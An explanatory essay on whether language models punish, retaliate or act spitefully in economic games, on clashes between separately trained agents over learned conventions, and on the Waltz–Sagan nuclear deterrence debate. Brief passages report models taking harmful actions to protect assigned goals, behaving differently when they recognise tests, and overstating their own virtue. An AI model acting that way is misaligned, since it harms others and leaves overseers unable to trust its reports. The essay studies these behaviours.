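Many language models will give up some of their own payoff to punish unfair behaviour, even in one-off games where they gain nothing by it. There is less evidence that they seek revenge or harm others for its own sake. This distinction matters because a willingness to punish can prevent or cause conflict, depending on what triggers the punishment.

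### When punishment deters

Suppose A can raid B for 10 units of compute, and B can destroy 3 of A's units for each unit of its own that it gives up. If B retaliates by giving up 4 units, A loses 12 and ends up 2 units worse off than if it had left B alone. If A expects this, it doesn't raid, and B doesn't have to give up anything. But if A raids by accident, or treats B's response as a new attack, retaliation can prolong the conflict, as it does when one of two tit-for-tat players defects by mistake. Each further response of this size loses the two sides 16 units between them.

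After a raid, an ideally rational B that cares only about its own units and will never meet A again has no reason to retaliate, but a vengeful B does. Macé and colleagues define vengefulness as intrinsically valuing harm to agents that seem to have wronged you or broken a norm, which makes it a form of spite. If B values its own units minus *s* times A's, it will give up 1 unit to destroy 3 of A's whenever *s* is above 1/3.

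If B feels this way only about raiders, its threat is believable, and A can avoid punishment by not raiding. If B feels this way about everyone, it attacks even if A doesn't raid. A loses 12 units either way, so it may as well raid B and get 10 back. General spite therefore doesn't deter raids, though it can still help B in bargaining by making its refusals more believable.

A third system, C, might also punish A for breaking a rule against raiding, even though C wasn't the victim. This can protect systems too weak to retaliate. But bystanders that don't coordinate may punish too much. If three of them each spend 4 units punishing A, A loses 36 units for a 10-unit raid.

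People also often punish those who cooperate. *How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game* (2025) describes public goods experiments with sixteen participant pools, in which punishment of people who had contributed was widespread. In some pools, this "antisocial punishment" was strong enough to cancel out the cooperation gained from punishment.

### How training could reward spite

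Suppose developers score each of *n* agents by its own units minus the average of its rivals' units. An agent that pays 1 unit to destroy 3 of one rival's units lowers that average by 3/(*n* − 1), so its score changes by 3/(*n* − 1) − 1:

| Number of agents | Change in score |
|---|---|
| 2 | +2 |
| 3 | +0.5 |
| 4 | 0 |
| 5 | −0.25 |

The attack therefore raises the attacker's relative score only when there are fewer than four agents. If three agents each attack a different rival, each loses 1 unit by attacking and 3 by being attacked. Together they lose 12 units, and their relative scores stay the same. If one agent alone stopped attacking, its relative score would fall by 0.5.

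The incentive remains in larger groups if developers keep only the top scorer, the case Macé and colleagues discuss. Suppose A has 49 units, B has 50, and eight other agents have 45 or fewer. A can take the lead by giving up 1 unit to destroy 3 of B's, which leaves A with 48 and B with 47.

Clifton compares relative scoring to natural selection, drawing on evolutionary work on spite by Hamilton (1970), Possajennikov (2000), and Gardner and West (2004). In the example, the advantage of harming one rival is shared among all the other agents, so an agent gains most from it when it has only a few rivals.

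Macé and colleagues suggest that training could also produce spite without relative scoring. An agent might learn that others give in to opponents who seem willing to accept the harm from a fight, or it might imitate people who take revenge. Training can also fail to correct overly harsh punishment. If two agents cooperate because each would punish a defection forever, neither defects during training, so the punishment never happens and training doesn't make it milder. A single mistake after deployment could set it off.

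Researchers already train language models on constant-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. In *SPIRAL*, models learn to reason by playing such games against continually improving versions of themselves. It isn't clear whether this makes models spiteful. Cook (2025), in *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025*, reported that the Center on Long-Term Risk had investigated whether such training leads to spitefulness more generally. The centre had not yet published the results.

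*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) found that ordinary reinforcement learning in multi-agent games made initially cooperative language models opportunistic. The trained models could exploit even advanced commercial models. Exploitation differs from spite because an exploiter harms others to gain something, and wouldn't give up one unit of its own payoff just to destroy three of another agent's.

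### Giving up points to stay ahead

*neuralFOMO* (Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues, 2025) tested for something closer to spite. Eight models chose how to allocate points between themselves and another model, whose moves the researchers had scripted. In one version, option A gave the chooser 5 points and the other model 7, while option B gave the chooser 4 and the other model 2. The remaining two options were worse for both.

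In one exchange, a Qwen 3 model gave up four points to reduce its opponent's score after the opponent made an aggressive choice. Llama 4 Maverick sometimes chose options that hurt both its opponent and itself. Mistral Small 3.2, which Ramamoorthy and colleagues describe as consistently cooperative, reliably chose option B and called it fair. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 also always chose B.

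But B isn't fairer than A, since one side is two points ahead in both. A model that chooses B gives up 1 point and lowers the other model's score by 5. The prompt may explain this choice, because it presented the game as a 100-point evaluation and later showed each model whether it was ahead or behind. Claude gave B's modest advantage in a "competitive evaluation" as one of its reasons. These models may have inferred that they were supposed to win. If so, their choices don't show that they value harm for its own sake.

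### Punishing a 16:14 split

*Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025), the largest of these studies, examined how bystanders enforce norms. One player divides 30 points with another, and an observer with 10 points can reduce the divider's earnings to zero by giving up a set number of its own, from 0 to 9. Each observer judged 60 cases, each with new players, covering every combination of these ten amounts and six splits from 15:15 to 20:10.

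The main study compared 1,017 people with 1,017 agents each from GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. Each agent received one person's age, gender and psychological test scores. All four models punished more often than people. The odds of punishing were about 12 times as high for o3-mini as for people, and about 45 times as high for DeepSeek-R1.

People punished more as the split became less equal, but the models' punishment rate jumped as soon as the split changed from 15:15 to 16:14, then stayed high. A 16:14 split leaves the second player only one point short of an equal share. If an observer spends 9 points to punish the first player, the three players are left with 15 of their original 40 points, and the second player is no better off. The game allowed no milder penalty, so we can't tell whether the models would have chosen one.

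All four models also gave less weight to the cost of punishing than people did. The two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, were more sensitive to it than the other two, and GPT-3.5 even tended to punish more when punishing cost more. One reason for the difference between the models and people may be that the points were worth nothing to the models, whereas the human participants could exchange them for a little money.

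Liu and colleagues asked models and people to rate their feelings after seeing each split. Observers were more likely to punish when they reported less pleasant feelings, and the correlation between pleasantness and punishment was much stronger for o3-mini (−0.73) than for people (−0.19). Asking for these ratings also increased punishment, and the increase was larger in three of the four models than in people.

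Liu and colleagues conclude that the models use something like emotion to make decisions. A simpler explanation is that asking a model about its feelings puts emotional language into the text it is continuing, which makes an angry response more likely. In people, answering a maths question on the same kind of grid didn't increase punishment as much as answering the question about feelings. That helps rule out the act of answering as the cause in people, but it doesn't show what happens in the models.

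### Does reasoning reduce punishment?

Besides cooperation, Li and Shirado tested how often the same models paid to punish someone who had failed to cooperate with them or with another player. They also measured the smallest share of a sum a model would accept in the ultimatum game, where rejecting an offer leaves both players with nothing. A higher minimum means the model is more willing to punish a low offer at its own expense.

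| Without → with extended reasoning | Punished as the victim (out of 100) | Punished as a bystander (out of 100) | Smallest share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 13 → 4 | 98 → 59 | 10% → 7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 100 → 74 | 100 → 81 | 9% → 8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 90 → 79 | 95 → 100 | 10% → 22% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → with extended thinking | Fell | Rose | Rose |

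Reasoning therefore reduced punishment by victims in all four families, but it reduced punishment by bystanders only in the OpenAI and Gemini models. DeepSeek-R1 never cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma or the public goods game, yet it punished unfairness towards others every time. A player that cares only about its own points wouldn't give up points to punish in a one-off game, so the results don't fit the simple explanation that reasoning makes models selfish.

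GPT-4o punished much more often as a bystander than as the victim. A vengeful agent would do the opposite, so this looks more like condemning unfair behaviour than taking revenge, though the games used to test the two roles may differ in other ways.

These results are compatible with those of Liu and colleagues, who compared reasoning models with people, because a model such as o1 can punish less than its predecessor and still punish more than most people would. In both studies, the model faced a yes-or-no choice about whether to punish a single wrongdoer, which may have suggested that punishing was the right answer.

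### Little sign of grudges

Teo had Qwen 2.5 models play a four-player public goods game. After each round, each player could assign up to 10 punishment points to each of the others, paying 1 token per point to remove 3 tokens from the target. If models retaliated, those that received more punishment in one round would give out more in the next. But the correlation between punishment received and punishment given in the next round was close to zero for all six model sizes, ranging from −0.13 to 0.12.

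However, the models had little opportunity to retaliate. Punishment was anonymous, and the printed prompt for the punishment stage showed only what the players had contributed in the current round. A model might not have known that anyone had punished it, and couldn't have known who. The program also recorded a zero whenever it couldn't read a model's answer, which could have hidden some retaliation.

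Some models instead punished the most generous players. The 1.5- and 14-billion-parameter models did this from the first round, before anyone could have had a grudge. The 32-billion-parameter model punished low contributors more. Teo warns that the pattern was unstable and changed with the wording. At every model size, the option to punish slightly reduced contributions in the last round, by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens, whereas it raised them by about 12 tokens in the human experiments used for comparison.

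Language-model agents can respond to harm when they can observe it. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), two players each choose a quantity, and a higher quantity reduces the other player's profit. Both do well if each chooses 3.75. When the researchers made one player raise its quantity to 5.625, the other, a language-model agent, raised its own to 5. After the first player cut its quantity to 2.5 as an apology, the agent returned to 3.75.

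That response barely reduced the agent's profit. According to the game's profit formula, its most profitable reply to 5.625 was about 4.7. Choosing 5 instead reduced its own profit by about 0.1 and its opponent's by about 1.8, while each player earns about 28 when both cooperate. Both players would also choose 5 in equilibrium, so the agent may simply have stopped cooperating. Repeated prisoner's dilemmas are ambiguous in the same way, because a player that answers defection with defection is also protecting itself.

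### From one-shot games to deployed agents

Small changes in the set-up can affect how often a model punishes. Cross, Haber and Yamins (2025), in *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement*, had GPT-4o agents watch a player refuse to share $10 and then decide whether to pay $2 to take $6 from that player. Without individual personas, every agent punished. When the researchers gave the agents different backgrounds and personalities, their decisions varied, as the researchers wanted. A high punishment rate may therefore partly reflect the character a model has been asked to play.

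Role-play could also hide malice. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) compares the motives that models and people report. Given that bias, a model that describes itself as forgiving might still choose to harm others. Ramamoorthy and colleagues found that models mostly denied being envious when asked directly, but several changed their choices when the researchers introduced competition.

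Emotional language might still reflect something that affects behaviour. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues found internal representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 (*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, 2026). Liu and colleagues studied other models and didn't look inside them, so we can't tell from their ratings whether similar representations caused the punishment.

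Deployed agents are also rarely offered punishment as an explicit option. They have to notice that someone has broken a rule, think of a way to punish them, and decide whether to do it. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) tested a related choice, in which a model could protect its goal only by causing harm. It presented the same conflict in formats ranging from a one-word choice to a simulated mailbox. Models chose harm less often when they had to discover the conflict for themselves. Presenting the conflict as fiction also reduced harmful choices, but the conflicts that produced more harm than others largely stayed the same. If punishment works similarly, one-shot games could help identify risky situations but overstate how often deployed agents would punish.

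When models can design the rules, they may prefer central enforcement to punishing one another. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), groups of agents discussed how to govern themselves in 30 runs. They proposed many penalties, all to be administered by the simulation or an overseer. They never proposed that members give up their own resources to punish one another, although an evolutionary search for good rules did produce such a rule. Central enforcement could reduce the risk of feuds, but independent AI systems may not have an overseer that they all accept.

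Chen, Hansen and Lu are more optimistic about what games can reveal. In *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, they propose estimating a model's preferences from its choices in games with incentives, then retraining the model and testing it again before deployment. They report that this approach changed a leading model's measured preferences and improved its safety in other settings. This suggests games can reveal something useful, but it doesn't show that they predict revenge. In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) argue for testing models under realistic pressure over several turns instead of relying on their answers about what they would do. Even then, a model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested, as Anthropic warns about its own constructed audits.

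A good test of spite would also need to separate harm for its own sake from punishment meant to influence others. One way is to make the punishment secret, so that it can't improve the punisher's reputation. Cross and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o agents that had personas. The agents punished much less often when nobody they would later deal with could find out, but a substantial share still paid to punish. Those agents may have been vengeful, or they may have been imitating people who believe unfairness deserves punishment.

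## Can separately trained agents clash over learned conventions?

Separately trained agents can clash because training often settles on one of several conventions that would have worked equally well. An agent trained only with copies of itself can't learn which of its conventions other agents don't share. If it also punishes agents that break its conventions, it may punish an unfamiliar agent that is trying to cooperate.

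### Copies and strangers

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a game in which two players who can't communicate each choose one of ten levers. Nine levers give 1 point if both players choose the same one, and the tenth gives 0.9. Players who choose different levers get nothing. An agent that trains with itself learns to choose a particular 1-point lever and scores 1 every time. But a separately trained agent has probably settled on a different lever, so two such agents match only about one time in nine. They would do much better by choosing the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one that stands out.

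Researchers measure this problem by comparing two scores. The self-play score is an agent's average result with the partner it trained with, usually a copy of itself. The cross-play score is the average result when agents from separate training runs play together. If the self-play score is high and the cross-play score is low, the agents rely on conventions that agents from other runs don't share.

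Hu and colleagues also studied Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can see everyone's cards except their own and give each other limited hints. Agents trained by a standard method averaged 23.97 out of 25 in self-play but only 2.52 in cross-play. In one mismatched pair, an agent used a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took it to mean "play your second card".

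Their remedy, Other-Play, randomly relabels the game for each agent during training, in ways that don't affect the score. In Hanabi it shuffles the colours, so one agent's red may be its partner's blue. A private code based on red then stops working, and the agents have to find signals that survive the shuffling. The researchers trained 12 agents with each of four methods:

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
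|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Standard with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Standard, also predicting which cards are playable | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Both additions | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Other-Play barely changed how well agents did with the partners they trained with. Twenty members of a board game club also scored higher on average with an Other-Play agent (15.75) than with a leading self-play agent (9.15).

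However, Other-Play only prevents conventions that relabelling can break. Some agents still learned that a hint about any colour meant "play your fifth card", a rule that shuffling the colours doesn't change. Developers also have to specify which relabellings are harmless, and finding them is computationally hard. Hu and colleagues had tried level-k reasoning without success, but in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) trained agents at several levels simultaneously and got competitive results without specified relabellings.

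Independent developers would also write their own versions of the training program. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) tested 11 versions of Other-Play in another cooperative game. Agents averaged 4.85 points with partners from a different version and 4.89 with partners from a separate run of the same version, so the differences in code did no measurable harm. But one team wrote all 11 versions using the same method.

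### Two ideas of a fair split

Both players get the same score in these games, so any convention works if everyone follows it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, the survey by Hammond and colleagues, would therefore class failures in these games as miscoordination, not conflict.

Its experiment on miscoordination paired two versions of GPT-3.5 as drivers. One had learned the American rule of pulling over to the right for emergency vehicles, and the other the Indian rule of pulling over to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. The researchers chose opposite rules on purpose, so the result shows how much harm a clash can do but doesn't measure how often clashes will arise.

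Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as AI systems improve. If all the agents want the same thing, one can announce its plan and the others can follow, since none has a reason to lie or refuse. Coordinating this way is harder when the agents prefer different plans.

Suppose A and B can carry out a joint project in two ways. Plan X pays A 8 units and B 2, and plan Y pays each of them 4. If they choose different plans, neither gets anything:

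| | B chooses X | B chooses Y |
|---|---|---|
| **A chooses X** | 8, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **A chooses Y** | 0, 0 | 4, 4 |

A's developers trained it to maximise the total, so it chooses X, which yields 10 units in total instead of 8. B's developers trained it to equalise shares, so it chooses Y. Each would do well with a copy of itself, but A and B get nothing when paired with each other.

Suppose both have also learned to punish partners who don't cooperate. Each agent's choice looks selfish to the other, because X gives A 4 units more than Y does and gives B 2 fewer. If each gives up 1 unit per round to destroy 3 of the other's, each loses 4 units per round, or 40 over ten rounds. Even under the plan it likes less, each would have come out ahead over those ten rounds, with A earning 40 units under Y or B earning 20 under X.

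The agents can clash even if neither is selfish. If A had learned to equalise payoffs and B to maximise the total, each would insist on the plan that pays it less, and they would still get nothing. Another developer might prefer to toss a coin between the plans, which gives A 6 units on average and B 3. In Kokotajlo's example, two AGIs go to war over the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions, but here both solutions select the coin toss.

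### Agents that can follow more than one norm

In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) studied this problem in trained agents. They use "normative disagreement" for cases where developers train agents on different principles for choosing among outcomes that benefit everyone. Such disagreement can't arise in every bargaining problem. For example, if one plan gave two agents payoffs of 3 and 2, and the other gave them 2 and 3, every impartial principle would recommend tossing a coin.

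The researchers trained agents in four games. Two of them, a repeated prisoner's dilemma and a similar game about collecting coins on a grid, each have one obvious way to cooperate. The third was a repeated game with exactly half the payoffs of plans X and Y. The fourth was another coin game, in which the players earn the highest total by always collecting certain coins together, but this benefits one player more than the other. An agent that cares about equality therefore expects the disadvantaged player to take some coins alone.

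Separately trained agents usually cooperated in the first two games. In the two bargaining games, agents did slightly worse with unfamiliar partners trained on the same principle than with their training partners, and much worse with unfamiliar partners trained on a different principle. In the last game, some agents treated a partner's attempt to follow an impartial principle as defection and punished it.

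Stastny and colleagues' remedy is a norm-adaptive agent, which can follow different norms in different circumstances. Theirs starts with one principle from a set. If its partner seems to be following a different principle, it picks again from the set, and it punishes only what it still considers defection. These are the scores in the last game, where 0 means that cooperation failed and 1 is the best possible result by one of the principles:

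| | Player 2: total | Player 2: equality | Player 2: adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: total** | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| **Player 1: equality** | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **Player 1: adaptive** | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Cooperation nearly collapsed when player 1 maximised the total and player 2 cared about equality, but not when they swapped principles. This is probably because a disadvantaged player takes coins alone only if it cares about equality, and a partner that maximises the total punishes it for doing so. Making just one player adaptive raised the score from 0.12 to at least 0.69.

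But flexibility can leave an agent worse off. If A accepts either plan and B insists on Y, they end up with Y, and A gets 4 units instead of 8. A's developers therefore have a reason to make it rigid. If B's developers reason the same way, the two systems will be committed to incompatible demands before they meet, as in a commitment race.

Stastny and colleagues argue that this trade-off remains even if the agents can communicate. Suppose A's strategy ensures that B can't do better than go along with X, which gives B 2 units. Then B can't get more than 2, even by insisting on Y. If B's strategy similarly ensures that A can't do better than go along with Y, A can't get more than 4. So if both agents use these strategies, A gets at most 4 units and B at most 2, which is less in total than either plan gives. To do better, at least one of them needs a strategy that its partner could exploit.

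### Cats, dogs and mazes

Stastny and colleagues' agents learned each game from scratch. Language models have much more in common before they start playing, but they can still clash. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) had models play a game in which one player sees a cat or a dog and the other guesses which it is. The first player can signal by turning a light on or off without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that its partner can see the animal. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points, and a wrong one loses them 10. If the partner is equally likely to read the light either way and always guesses, signalling earns 0 points on average, while removing the wall guarantees a net 5.

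Gemini 3 Pro consistently turned the light on for a cat, so it did well with copies of itself. In a game with GPT-5.2, Gemini wrote in its reasoning that neither meaning was inherently better, but it signalled anyway. GPT-5.2 concluded that the "natural convention" was for the light to mean dog. Although the prompts explained cross-play and set a high cross-play score as the goal, pairs generally scored well below the guaranteed 5 points.

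GPT-5.2 removed the wall in about 75% of cases, but in about 5% when the researchers told it that its partner was a copy of itself. It then turned the light on no matter which animal it saw, so the signal carried no information.

More capable models weren't reliably better at this game. Qwen3-14B, a small model, nearly always removed the wall, while the much larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking always turned the light on. More reasoning made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 more likely to remove the wall, but Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5 mini coordinated worse when they reasoned more.

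Models that can talk to each other still need to agree on what their words mean. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) tested pairs of models on a maze. Each model had a map of the same maze with about half the squares hidden, and the two had to agree on every move. Even two copies of Grok 3 got confused when one gave the row before the column and the other assumed the opposite order. But the odds of a disagreement were 40% lower between copies of the same model than between different models.

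Partners often adopted each other's way of describing the maze, which helped when a strong model spoke first. OpenAI's o3 and the weaker GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.77 on average when o3 started, and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini did. In one game that GPT-4.1 mini started, o3 copied its partner's less careful style and didn't try to establish a shared map.

### Do shared data and protocols make conventions converge?

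Models from different developers learn from much of the same text, so they might learn the same conventions. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 models on questions where the aim is to give the same answer as someone else without communicating. The models often did at least as well as people. They did worse when the obvious answer depended on culture. Models from the same family matched each other more often than models in a mixed group did.

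Mixed teams have also done reasonably well at Hanabi. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026), teams made up only of Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 points, and teams made up only of o4-mini averaged 11.3. Mixed teams of the two scored in between, with no collapse like the one Hu and colleagues found. This evidence is preliminary and comes from one pair of models.

Models also converge somewhat on fairness, since all four that Liu and colleagues tested punished even slightly unequal splits. But that game had an obvious equal split, and the players had no competing reason to prefer a different one.

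Models agree less when their preferences differ. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) found that copies of one model often coordinated better than a standard equilibrium would predict. But open models coordinated worse than predicted in the battle of the sexes, a game where both players want to match but prefer different outcomes, as with plans X and Y.

Models also judge the same behaviour by different norms. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025) found that Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 8B partly followed a norm under which helping is good only if the recipient has a good reputation. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet used very different norms from each other, even though they come from the same developer. An agent that disapproves of helping wrongdoers might punish a partner that helped one out of generosity.

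Even so, negotiations between language models rarely end in deadlock. The models in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* reached agreement 98.9% of the time, and those in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* accepted most offers. Their readiness to accept may be preventing clashes over fairness but leading to worse deals. In *From Chats to Markets* (2026), Claude came close to the largest possible joint gain only 21.2% of the time, and GPT-5.4 only 14.5%. For each model, only about 8% of results were both efficient and fair. If developers train models to hold out for better terms, differences in their norms could cause more clashes.

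Standard communication protocols for agents can remove some misunderstandings. But Davidson and colleagues point out that nobody can define a protocol for every situation in advance, or force independent parties to use it. Agents whose protocol settles whether rows come before columns could also still disagree about whether A should get 8 units or 4.

Hayler and colleagues gave all the models the same general instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions. In the cat-and-dog game, the models then consistently removed the wall. In other games, the instruction made them too cautious, and they kept choosing the safe option when they could have developed a convention as they played.

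Agents that meet repeatedly may not need such an instruction. According to *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026), recent work indicates that populations of language models can develop shared conventions by interacting. But two populations that develop separately could end up with different conventions, and models don't all adapt the same way. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 copied its group's generosity towards outsiders but not its favouritism towards members. None of the OpenAI models showed this pattern.

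### Would ideally rational agents avoid the problem?

An ideally rational agent would avoid some of these failures. In the cat-and-dog game, it would remove the wall if it had no idea how its partner would read the light. In the lever game, it would choose the 0.9 lever if it expected its partner to reason the same way. It would also consider whether its partner's unexpected choice came from a different principle before treating that choice as defection.

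But rationality alone doesn't determine whether the systems choose plan X or plan Y. Both are equilibria, since each system does best by matching the other's choice. In a third equilibrium, A chooses X with probability 2/3 and B chooses Y with probability 2/3. They then choose different plans about 56% of the time, and A averages only 2.7 units and B only 1.3.

Two rigid agents would always fail in this game if they were trained on different principles and would never fail otherwise. Rigid agents can therefore do better or worse than ideally rational ones, depending on whether their developers happened to choose the same principle.

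If ideally rational agents could talk, they might agree to toss a coin. But each would have a reason to pretend that its training left it unable to accept any plan but the one it prefers. Bargainers in Abreu and Gul's model imitate obstinate types in the same way.

Developers could instead agree on a rule before training. For games in which everyone wants the same outcome, Hu and colleagues prove that no developer gains by abandoning Other-Play while the others use it. A rule for dividing gains is harder to agree on, because developers may be able to predict which rule will favour them. If one developer's systems usually end up in A's position and another's in B's, the first will want to maximise the total and the second will want equal shares, so the developers themselves will disagree over X and Y.

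## What does the nuclear proliferation debate show?

Since the 1980s, political scientists have argued about whether leaders' rationality is enough to keep nuclear-armed states at peace. Kenneth Waltz thought that even modestly rational leaders would avoid nuclear war, so a slow spread of nuclear weapons would make the world safer. Scott Sagan replied that leaders don't control everything their armed forces do, and that a war could start without any leader wanting it. They disagreed about whether dangerous errors become rarer as the stakes rise, a question that also mattered in the three-move crisis.

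### Waltz's case for deterrence

In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, Waltz (1981) began with the claim that miscalculation causes wars. In 1914, neither Germany nor France tried very hard to avoid fighting, because each hoped to win even though it thought the sides were evenly matched. Countries with conventional weapons can take such gambles because they expect even a defeat to do limited damage.

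His next premise was that nuclear weapons make the damage from war both enormous and easy to estimate. Each strategic warhead an enemy delivers can badly damage at least one city, and a government facing that doesn't need to know whether the damage would reach two cities or ten.

Leaders therefore don't have to calculate well, only to be "sensitive to costs", a phrase Waltz took from the political scientist Shai Feldman. Waltz pointed out that the Ugandan dictator Idi Amin stopped goading Britain once it seemed that British troops might come.

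Nuclear deterrence can work even when leaders badly misjudge the risk of retaliation. Suppose a leader would gain 10 points by seizing some territory, but would lose 1,000 if the victim retaliated with nuclear weapons. Attacking is worthwhile only if the chance of retaliation is below 1%. If the true chance is 50%, a leader who underestimates it tenfold, at 5%, still doesn't attack. By contrast, in the dispute over 100 units of compute, two systems ended up fighting when each overestimated its chance of winning by 20 percentage points.

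The argument also requires that the victim can strike back. Waltz thought this was easy to arrange, because warheads are small and an attacker would have to be certain of destroying all of them. In 1962, American air commanders promised to destroy 90% of the Soviet missiles in Cuba but wouldn't guarantee 100%. A small nuclear state might deploy ten real weapons and ten dummies, and let others believe it had more.

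Finally, states must be able to wait out a false alarm without losing their weapons, and must prevent accidental or unauthorised launches. Waltz expected new nuclear states to do both because they have every incentive to.

### What organisations do with an incentive

In *More Will Be Worse*, a revised version of a 1994 article, Sagan objects to the assumption that states do whatever they have an incentive to do. According to a summary on Stanford FSI's *Arms Control* page, pessimists like him start from the fact that military organisations and bureaucracies control the weapons, and they don't claim that statesmen are irrational.

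Large organisations follow routines, accept the first option that seems good enough, and look for information where they have looked before. They often pursue a narrow target, such as the number of aircraft ready to fly, and lose sight of its purpose. Their departments also compete with one another. Sagan used these ideas, which come partly from Herbert Simon's work, to examine three requirements of deterrence.

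The first is that a state with nuclear weapons doesn't attack a rival that is still building them. In 1953, General Nathan Twining of the US Air Force warned that the country would have to consider general war before the Soviet Union became able to destroy it. Other senior officers also favoured preventive war, but Truman and Eisenhower rejected it. Eisenhower asked a group of officers what they would do with a victory that left a starving, ungoverned wasteland from the Elbe to Vladivostok. Sagan fears that officers with the same views will prevail where civilian control is weaker, though he doesn't claim that the United States nearly attacked.

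These officers weren't necessarily reasoning badly. If they wanted to win a war they thought was coming, it made sense to fight early, as in Fearon's account of preventive war. A preventive attack would therefore be a calculated conflict from the officers' point of view, even if it was a terrible choice for the country.

The second requirement is that enough weapons survive an attack. In June 1967, Egypt had more than twice as many combat aircraft as Israel. Egypt's air force flew patrols at dawn, when it expected an attack, and routinely ended them at 7:30. Israel attacked at 7:45, while the planes were refuelling and the crews were at breakfast, and destroyed most of the force. The United States built forces that could survive an attack, but Sagan found that civilians had to push the armed services to build them. The navy's leaders, for example, hadn't wanted to pay for submarine-launched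 missiles.

### Accidents that careful people can't prevent

The third requirement is that nobody launches a weapon by accident or without authorization. Here Sagan drew on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who developed his theory of normal accidents after a nuclear reactor partly melted down at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979.

Perrow's *Getting to Catastrophe* (2012) defines a normal accident as one that happens even though everyone tries hard to be safe. The system is so complex that two or more small failures interact in a way nobody foresaw. The failures then spread because the system's parts are tightly coupled, so each step quickly triggers the next and leaves little time to intervene. Such accidents are "normal" because they are built into the system, though they may still be rare. *Book Review*, a discussion of his 1984 book, quotes his comparison with death, which is normal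 even though each person dies only once.

Adding safety devices can make matters worse by making the system more complex. The US Strategic Air Command, which ran the country's nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, kept a bomber carrying thermonuclear weapons circling above a radar station at Thule in Greenland. The bomber was there to check whether any loss of contact with the station was due to a fault or a Soviet attack. If the bomber had crashed and a weapon had exploded, the explosion would have looked like confirmation of an attack. According to Sagan, nobody at headquarters had imagined this possibility.

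It can be hard to tell which accidents the theory explains. In *Fukushima and the Inevitability of Accidents* (2011), Perrow cited the Fukushima nuclear disaster as the kind of cascade that normal accidents produce. By 2012, he no longer counted it as a normal accident, because the plant's owner had admitted ignoring warnings about earthquakes and tsunamis. A disaster that better management could have prevented supports the less pessimistic view that organisations can run dangerous systems safely through backups, training and learning from mistakes. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability* criticises both theories and proposes an alternative.

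### One crisis, two explanations

Waltz saw the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 as evidence that nuclear weapons make leaders extremely cautious. Kennedy and Khrushchev had little to gain by fighting and might have lost everything, so they looked for a way to end the crisis without war.

Sagan looked instead at what the armed forces did during those two weeks. In California, SAC put nuclear warheads on nine of its ten test missiles, then fired the tenth across the Pacific because a test was already scheduled. In Montana, officers rigged their missiles to give themselves the ability to launch independently, and someone later altered the evidence to hide this from higher authorities. On 28 October, NORAD, the command that watches for attacks on North America, received a report that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Tampa. A radar operator had inserted a test tape, and NORAD learned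 that the report was false only after no explosion occurred.

Both accounts can be true, since cautious leaders may command organisations that take risks the leaders don't know about. It is hard to say how close any of these incidents came to causing a war. The missile launch in California, for example, would have mattered only if Soviet intelligence had learned of the warheads and mistaken the test for an attack.

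### The alarms of 1979 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, a test scenario of a Soviet missile attack appeared on NORAD's live warning displays. NORAD launched ten fighters, and the president's emergency command aircraft took off without him. Defense Secretary Harold Brown described the incident to President Carter in a memo attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). Officers had noticed inconsistencies within a minute and dismissed the warning in less than six, because satellites and radars were working normally and showed no missiles. Brown concluded that the system corrected errors before they could spread.

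Other accounts are less reassuring. Later records summarised by the National Security Archive indicate that NORAD concluded an attack was under way eight minutes after its screens showed 1,400 missiles approaching. Brown reported no increase in the alert level of nuclear forces, but the Union of Concerned Scientists writes that missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes.

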